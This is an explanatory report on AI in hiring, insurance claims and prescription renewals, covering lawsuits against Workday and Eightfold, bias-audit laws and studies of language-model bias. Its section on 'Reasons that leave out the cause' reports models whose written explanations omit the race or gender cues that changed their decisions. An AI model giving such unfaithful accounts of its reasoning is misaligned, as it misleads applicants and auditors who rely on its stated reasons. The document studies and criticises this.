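In June 2026 she also let the applicants use California's anti-discrimination law, even for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable too. The applicants would still have to prove the discrimination.

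One applicant, a cancer survivor with asthma, may also argue that the software penalises signs of illness, such as a gap in employment during treatment. The judge threw out a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

By late September 2026, the applicants were seeking class status, which would extend the case well beyond the age claim. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. Courts have so far ruled on what the applicants may try to prove, but none has found that Workday's software discriminates.

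### Workday's defence, and the missing ages

Workday says it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with the job advertisement, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built these features with different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. If so, fewer employers screen applicants with the same software than Workday's customer list suggests. Workday has more than 11,500 customers. The applicants' statements described roughly 600 employers, of which only 112 had switched on a disputed feature.

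Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. That could be a good reason to remove someone from the case, because software that never scored an applicant can't have harmed her. But applicants can't check this without a court's help, because the records belong to Workday and its customers.

The company adds that people reported the same results, rejection or silence, from employers that used the features and employers that didn't. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the software cuts an older applicant's chance of an interview by two-fifths, from 5 percent at an ordinary employer to 3 percent at one that uses it. If she applies to 20 of each, she has a 36 percent chance of getting no interviews from the first group and a 54 percent chance of getting none from the second. About one such applicant in five would get no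 interviews from either group and see no difference, and most of the others would get too few to notice one.

Comparing the results of older and younger applicants across a very large number of applications could reveal a gap like that. Workday says the applicants' expert didn't do this for age, because the data they received don't include ages. The missing comparison is a serious weakness in an age discrimination case, but it doesn't show that the software is fair.

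Workday told HR Dive that its tools aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That rules out a crude filter like iTutorGroup's, but software can still discriminate through other facts, such as a graduation date, which reveals a person's approximate age. Amsterdam's welfare model left out nationality but still showed bias in tests.

Workday also says it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups, but outsiders may not get to see all of those tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that some bias-testing data Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction may be confidential, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a review by another law firm, Epstein Becker Green. The judge held that the underlying facts about how the tools perform are not confidential. The ruling follows the usual protection for legal advice, but it gives vendors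 a reason to run their most revealing tests through lawyers.

If Judge Lin breaks up the collective, its members could still sue separately. Hardly any would, because one rejected job application is seldom worth the cost of suing a software company.

### The Eightfold case: hiring scores as credit reports

Another lawsuit does not depend on proving discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, sued Eightfold AI in January 2026. They allege that it secretly collected applicants' social media profiles, location data and online activity, then gave employers a score from 0 to 5 for each applicant's "likelihood of success". According to the complaint, as summarised in Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), Eightfold also labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human saw their applications.

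Their main claim rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers background reports used in hiring as well as credit reports. If it applies, people must be told about the report, give permission for it, get a warning if an employer rejects them because of it, and have a way to dispute mistakes. Job applicants usually get stuck at these steps. Suppose Eightfold's data show that a woman left her last job in 2021, when she left in 2024. She could see the error and have it fixed. It is less clear what she could do if every fact was right and the software still gave her a score of two out of five.

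The law sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, according to National Law Review. Damages for a million applicants would be at least $100 million, and no one would have to prove which of them would have been hired. This would give vendors a reason to care about rejected applicants, which is something employers mostly lack.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its software works with data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide. It argues that it sells a tool employers use internally, while the law is aimed at companies that compile and sell reports. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) quotes it as calling the act a lasting solution "to a different problem". The defence seems reasonable if the software only reads the résumé an applicant sends in, but poor if it adds facts from elsewhere. The two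 sides disagree about what the software does. The judge heard arguments on August 4, 2026 and had not ruled by about the start of September.

### Duties that apply before anyone complains

Both lawsuits began years after the software had become common. Some governments have instead told employers and vendors what to do in advance.

| Rules | Who must do what | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
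| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers get a yearly outside bias audit, publish a summary and tell applicants about the software | The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | July 2023 |
| California, civil rights rules | Employers must not discriminate through automated systems | The state's Civil Rights Department and the courts | October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Businesses explain how they use the software and let people opt out, with exceptions | The state privacy agency | January 2027 |
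| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Organisations that use the software give notices and disclosures | The state attorney general | January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Vendors test and document their systems; employers supervise them and tell applicants | National authorities | December 2027 |

Nobody can have paid a penalty yet under the last three, and Epstein Becker Green's review of 2026 mentions no employer or vendor penalised under the others.

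### What New York's audits measure

A New York bias audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio for women is 30 percent divided by 40 percent, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city only requires employers to publish the ratio, so they can keep using software that scores below 0.8.

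The audits don't cover age or disability, so even a perfect result would have no bearing on most of Mobley's case. They also don't test whether the software picks good workers, and a program that chose applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and an employer can conclude that its recruiters still do the judging. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs didn't count. An applicant looking at their websites couldn't tell which.

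In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller concluded that the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, so an employer that ignored the law altogether was harder to catch than one that published a poor audit. No fine under the law had become public by the time of the state audit. The city has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

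### The states and Europe

California's civil rights rules apply the state's existing ban on discrimination to software that makes or "facilitates" an employment decision. They don't require a bias test, but investigators and courts may consider whether the employer ran one, so an employer that didn't can't count on ignorance as a defense. Enforcement still depends on complaints, and an applicant has little basis for one until she learns that software was involved. The state's privacy rules should help applicants find that out starting in January.

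California's new No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed around the end of September 2026, leaves out job applicants. It stops employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline workers. Workers must also get written notice and the name of someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The law gives applicants no such notice, and unlike fired workers, they usually don't know they have been rejected and have no colleagues to ask.

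Colorado's 2024 law went furthest. It would have required employers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that it forced the state's political views on AI developers, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and in May the state replaced it with one that drops the yearly assessments and concentrates on notice and disclosure.

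A notice can help someone whose record contains a mistake. It helps much less with a small disadvantage spread over thousands of applicants, because none of them can detect it from their own rejection. The old law would have required employers to look for this kind of disadvantage.

From October 2027, Connecticut employers that use such software to interact directly with applicants will have to disclose the product's trade name. Someone with ten rejections could then check whether the same product was involved in all of them. Applicants in the Workday case have needed a court's help to find this out.

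The EU's AI Act classifies most software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Before selling it, a vendor must examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must keep the system's logs, tell applicants that it is being used and assign competent staff to oversee it. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

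The Act is the most complete of these laws because it imposes duties on vendors before their software rejects anyone. But vendors of hiring software mostly certify their own compliance, and the exemption for older software, which weakens the Act's right to an explanation, also applies to these duties.

### Washington's retreat from disparate impact

The US federal government is withdrawing from cases like Mobley's. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. The EEOC, which had supported Mobley a year earlier, deleted its guidance on testing hiring software for unequal effects. The order doesn't repeal the statutes, so applicants can still sue. But they must pay for the experts and the years of litigation themselves, or find lawyers willing to take the risk.

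The EEOC can still pursue an employer like iTutorGroup, whose software contained an explicit age limit. Modern software is more likely to learn a pattern that disadvantages older people without anyone intending it. Texas took a similar approach in a law that took effect in January 2026, which forbids using AI with intent to discriminate but doesn't treat unequal results alone as a violation.

The administration also wants to limit what states can do. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider burdensome, and the Justice Department set up a task force to do this. By about September 2026, the task force had not brought a case of its own, although the department had joined xAI's case.

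Only Congress or the courts can override the state laws. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them regulate how employers use AI. Epstein Becker Green expects the existing hiring laws to survive if the bill passes, but it could limit new ones. A state could still require employers to notify applicants, but it might have trouble requiring a vendor to change how it trains its model, and a fault in the model would affect every employer that used it.

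## What language models change

Most of the harms described so far came from fixed rules and statistical scores, and a capable language model could have prevented some of them. The form that recorded no foot problems for an amputee had no place to mention the amputation, but a model reading the assessor's notes would probably have noticed it. Language models may also cope better with incomplete records. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of sorting emergency patients by urgency and found that language models held up better than conventional machine learning when data were missing or the patients differed from those in the training data.

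Language models partly answer the old complaint that a formula can't take account of an unusual fact, such as a broken leg that will keep a professor from his usual trip to the cinema. They don't stop an organization that wants to refuse people from doing so, and a well-written refusal may be harder to challenge than a crude one.

### A policy in one sentence

Unlike a risk score, which predicts one target chosen by its developers, a general-purpose language model has no target until somebody gives it a task. Its output therefore depends on how the vendor trained it, what the deployer asks for in the prompt, and which documents are in the file.

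Suppose an insurer uses a model to review 1,000 requests for physiotherapy, and in 200 of them the record doesn't make clear whether the patient has already tried exercises at home. If the insurer writes a prompt instructing the model to ask the clinic whenever a record is unclear, those 200 patients wait a few days. If the insurer changes only that instruction, so that the model recommends refusal instead, all 200 may lose the treatment.

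ICE had to edit its software to stop it from recommending release. With a language model, anyone who can edit the prompt can make an equally large change with one sentence, which may look like routine guidance. An auditor would therefore want to see every version of the prompt.

### Résumés with the names changed

To test a model for discrimination, researchers usually give it the same résumé under different names and compare the results. Models often pass if the prompt tells them not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks suspected that these tests were too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), they used real résumés from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

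With a bare prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 percentage points to 11 for the model Mistral Small. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

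These gaps run in the opposite direction to those researchers found when they sent matched résumés to human employers. The gaps remained about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the mentions of diversity from Meta's description of its culture, which might otherwise have explained the result. Leaving out names doesn't solve the problem either. When Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

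Small changes to the prompt had unexpected effects. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. An employer that upgraded its model without changing the prompt could have ended up interviewing almost nobody.

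These experiments left out detailed job descriptions, which real employers normally provide, and covered only two races and two sexes. They didn't test age, the central issue in the Workday case. *PopResume* (2026) addresses a different limitation by testing résumé screeners on a dataset meant to represent the population.

### Removing race from inside the model

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model than changing the prompt. A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for text about Black people with those for text about white people, and the difference gave them a direction in the model's internal space that tracks race. They did the same for gender.

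They then moved every activation to a neutral point along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If text about white candidates averages 2 on this measure and text about Black candidates averages 6, the edit sets the measure to 4 for every candidate and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

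In the four open models the researchers edited, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method also reduced the bias that came from college names, although the researchers had found the direction using other text. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have. The employer would depend on the vendor to make the edit.

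### Bias or brittleness?

Consistency was one of the main arguments for formulas, and language models may lack it. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models that summarise résumés and models that rank applicants. Changing the race a résumé suggested altered the summaries in meaningful ways more often than changing the gender did. The rankings were highly sensitive to both changes, but they could be just as sensitive to edits unrelated to race or gender. The researchers suggest that some apparent unfairness comes from a general sensitivity to small edits.

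An auditor can distinguish bias against a group from sensitivity to irrelevant details by counting how many decisions change in each direction. If new names change the decision on 80 of 1,000 résumés, 70 in favour of one group and 10 in favour of the other, the gap between the groups is 6 points. If rewriting the dates in another format also changes 80 decisions, 40 each way, no group loses, but 80 people's chances depended on how they typed a date. A bias audit like New York's, which only compares groups, would miss this second problem.

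Applicants may also gain or lose depending on whether a person or a model wrote their résumé. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines the tendency of models to favour text written by models, which would penalise people who write their own applications. Human employers may also prefer résumés written with software help, since an earlier study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found that such help increased hires. But when a model does the screening, an applicant could improve her chances by guessing which model the employer uses and writing her résumé with it, which has nothing to do with the job.

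### Patients described differently

Tests of language models in medicine use the same method. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who took 1,000 emergency cases and wrote 32 versions of each. The versions kept the same clinical facts but changed the description of the patient's race, income, housing or sexuality. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

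The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended a mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income than for those with low or middle incomes. All nine models showed these patterns.

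Unnecessary invasive procedures can injure patients, so more care isn't always better. The result for scans is the most relevant to insurance, because scans often need prior authorization. If an insurer's model judged medical necessity in the same way, it could approve a scan for a rich patient and refuse one for a poor patient with identical symptoms. This is only a possibility, because Omar and colleagues tested clinical advice rather than insurance decisions.

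### How far old results carry over

Karvonen and Marks tested models from several vendors, and they mention an earlier benchmark that also found bias against men, so the pattern isn't limited to one product. Another large study they cite found gaps of only 1 to 2 percent. All these figures come from models released by mid-2025, so they may not hold for the models on sale in late 2026. Vendors may have reduced the gaps since then, or training may have introduced others.

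But deployers don't always use the latest model. The Home Office's asylum tool uses GPT-4o, one of the models Karvonen and Marks found to be biased in hiring. That doesn't show that its asylum summaries are biased, but the Home Office could run a similar test by changing only an applicant's nationality or religion in a transcript and comparing the summaries. An employer would need to repeat such a test with its own prompt whenever it changed the prompt or the model, because the résumé results depended heavily on both.

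### Reasons that leave out the cause

A language model can write every rejected applicant a letter explaining the decision, but the reasons in the letter may not be the ones that decided the case. If they aren't, the letter doesn't provide what advocates of fair procedure have been asking for.

Karvonen and Marks checked whether models mentioned race or gender in their explanations in the tests where they showed a bias. They searched the explanations for words about race or gender and had GPT-4o read them, and neither method found any mention. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning at length before it answered, had changed its decision when only the signals of race or gender changed. Its reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of them.

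Suppose a man's rejection letter cites a lack of leadership experience, but the model would have accepted the same résumé under a woman's name. He can gather proof of his leadership and ask the employer to reconsider. The model may then reject him again and give another plausible reason, and he could not learn the real cause from either letter. An auditor who read 10,000 such letters could conclude that the system was fair.

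Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's stated reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where it needs the steps to reach an answer. Screening résumés is easy enough that a model can produce a plausible justification for either decision. A complicated insurance claim might fall between the two.

Changing one fact and rerunning the file can still show what caused a decision, as it can with a score, though the deployer may need to do this many times and count how often the decision changes. The EU's highest court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed their result. The deployer should use reruns to tell them this, because asking the model to explain itself would only produce more generated text.

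The reason an AI system gives for a refusal can help someone appeal even if it isn't what caused the refusal, provided the reviewer requires that reason to justify the refusal on its own. If an insurer refuses an operation because the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy, and her records show that she has, the reviewer should overturn the refusal whatever caused it. This protects a patient whose claim meets written criteria, but it does little for one of 400 applicants for a job, since an employer can find a true and respectable reason to reject almost any of them.

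### If the deployer asks for refusals

An insurer could instruct a model to turn down valid claims. An order to refuse one claim in five regardless of the evidence would be obviously improper, but an order to approve claims only when the record leaves no doubt could pass for a strict policy and might deny care to as many people.

Before releasing a model, a vendor could adapt the planted-error test suggested for human reviewers. It would run 200 clearly valid claims through the model under a neutral prompt, the strict prompt and the openly improper prompt. It would then publish how many claims the model denied under each prompt and whether it objected to the instructions. A model that objected only to the openly improper prompt would offer patients little protection, because few insurers would write such a prompt.

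Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It divides people into those Claude acts for and everyone else. Claude acts for Anthropic, for "operators" (the businesses that build products with it) and for users, who type messages to it. Anthropic gives them priority in that order, with exceptions.

When an insurer uses Claude to read claims, Anthropic calls the insurer an operator and an employee who types in questions a user. The patient is usually neither, and her medical record counts as material for Claude to assess. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest with people in her position and care about their wellbeing, but not to represent their interests. It gives the example of a negotiation, where Claude is considerate towards the other side but still works for the side it represents.

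Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager, following unexplained instructions if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for them. Claude should give an instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could do. If an operator and a user want conflicting things, Claude should normally follow the operator, unless that would significantly harm third parties. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others.

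Under these principles, Claude should reject the order to refuse one valid claim in five. The strict policy is harder to judge, because insurers may legitimately ask for good evidence, and Claude sees one file at a time, so it can't tell how many deserving patients the policy turns away.

Users have more specific protections. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should never help with clearly illegal actions against them, including discrimination. A patient who argues with an insurer's chatbot is a user and gets these protections. If the insurer instead runs her file through Claude, she has to rely on the more general rules about harm to others, although the refusal may be just as serious. Most people seeking treatment, jobs or asylum are in this second position. The constitution also only states Anthropic's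 aims, so tests like the ones above are needed to find out how a model behaves.

### What the vendors permit

Vendors also set conditions for their customers. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
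| Rejecting a job applicant or an insurance request | A qualified person with power to change the result must meaningfully review it | A human must review it |
| Approving care that a clinician ordered | No review needed if the approval is complete | No separate rule |
| Telling the person that AI was involved | Required | Not among the conditions for high-stakes decisions |
| Summarising a file for someone else to decide | Exempt | No separate rule |
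| Parole and other criminal justice decisions | Banned, even as suggestions | Law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval |

Anthropic's exemption for full approvals resembles the approve-only rule that Mello and colleagues proposed for insurers. Its disclosure rule would help job applicants find out that software was involved but, unlike Connecticut's new law, doesn't require the employer to name the product. The exemption for summaries leaves out systems like the Home Office's.

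The rules have become broader. In an earlier update, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only where a model's output went to consumers, which left out much of the back-office work of insurers and employers. Anthropic can still agree to different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI can still exempt particular partners.

The main weakness of vendors' usage policies is enforcement. A vendor can monitor what goes into and comes out of its model, and can cut off a customer. It can't easily see what happens next in the customer's office, so it wouldn't know whether a doctor had studied a refusal or signed it in 1.2 seconds. Because the policies are terms between the vendor and its customers, they give a rejected job applicant no appeal, though she could report the employer to the vendor if she knew which model it used. No vendor monitors a deployer that runs an open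 model on its own computers.

### Utah's prescription trial

Utah is testing how much authority to give a language model when patients ask it for help. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes the system as based on a language model. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment, change one, or supply addictive drugs.

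According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it won't intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state won't enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract.

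The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives patients protections that people rarely get from insurers or employers. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and anyone harmed can still sue. The company must also report each month how many requests its system accepted and refused and how often doctors agreed with it. The state can end the trial at any time.

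The trial has three phases. In the first, a doctor must authorise every renewal. In the second, the company will check 10 percent of cases, and in the third it will check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the trial was still in its first phase after seven months, and gave results from the first five months. The table converts the article's percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

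| What happened | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | about 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor approved | about 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor approved | about 22 |
| AI declined to renew, and the doctor agreed | about 193 |
| AI declined to renew, and the doctor thought it too cautious | about 87 |

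These are encouraging figures for a system that mostly errs towards caution, but the evidence is limited. The sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed whether Doctronic should have to consult the patient's existing health record. The office has also begun an independent review.

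Approval is the safe answer in insurance but not in this trial. A patient whose prescription is wrongly renewed may keep taking a drug that now harms her, while a wrongful refusal usually means a visit to a doctor. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more, after doctors found some refusals too cautious. That would help some of the 87 patients, but it could also add to the 22. In the second phase, a 10 percent check would catch only about two of those 22.

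The state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary patients unlikely. The first phase was due to cover 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent, because at that rate there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of no cases (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The state also had no solid evidence yet that the system improved anyone's health.

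In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the trial to be suspended immediately. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to News From The States. Doctors will no longer do so once the second phase begins, so the independent review needs to report before then. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Utah had widened its experiment to three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.
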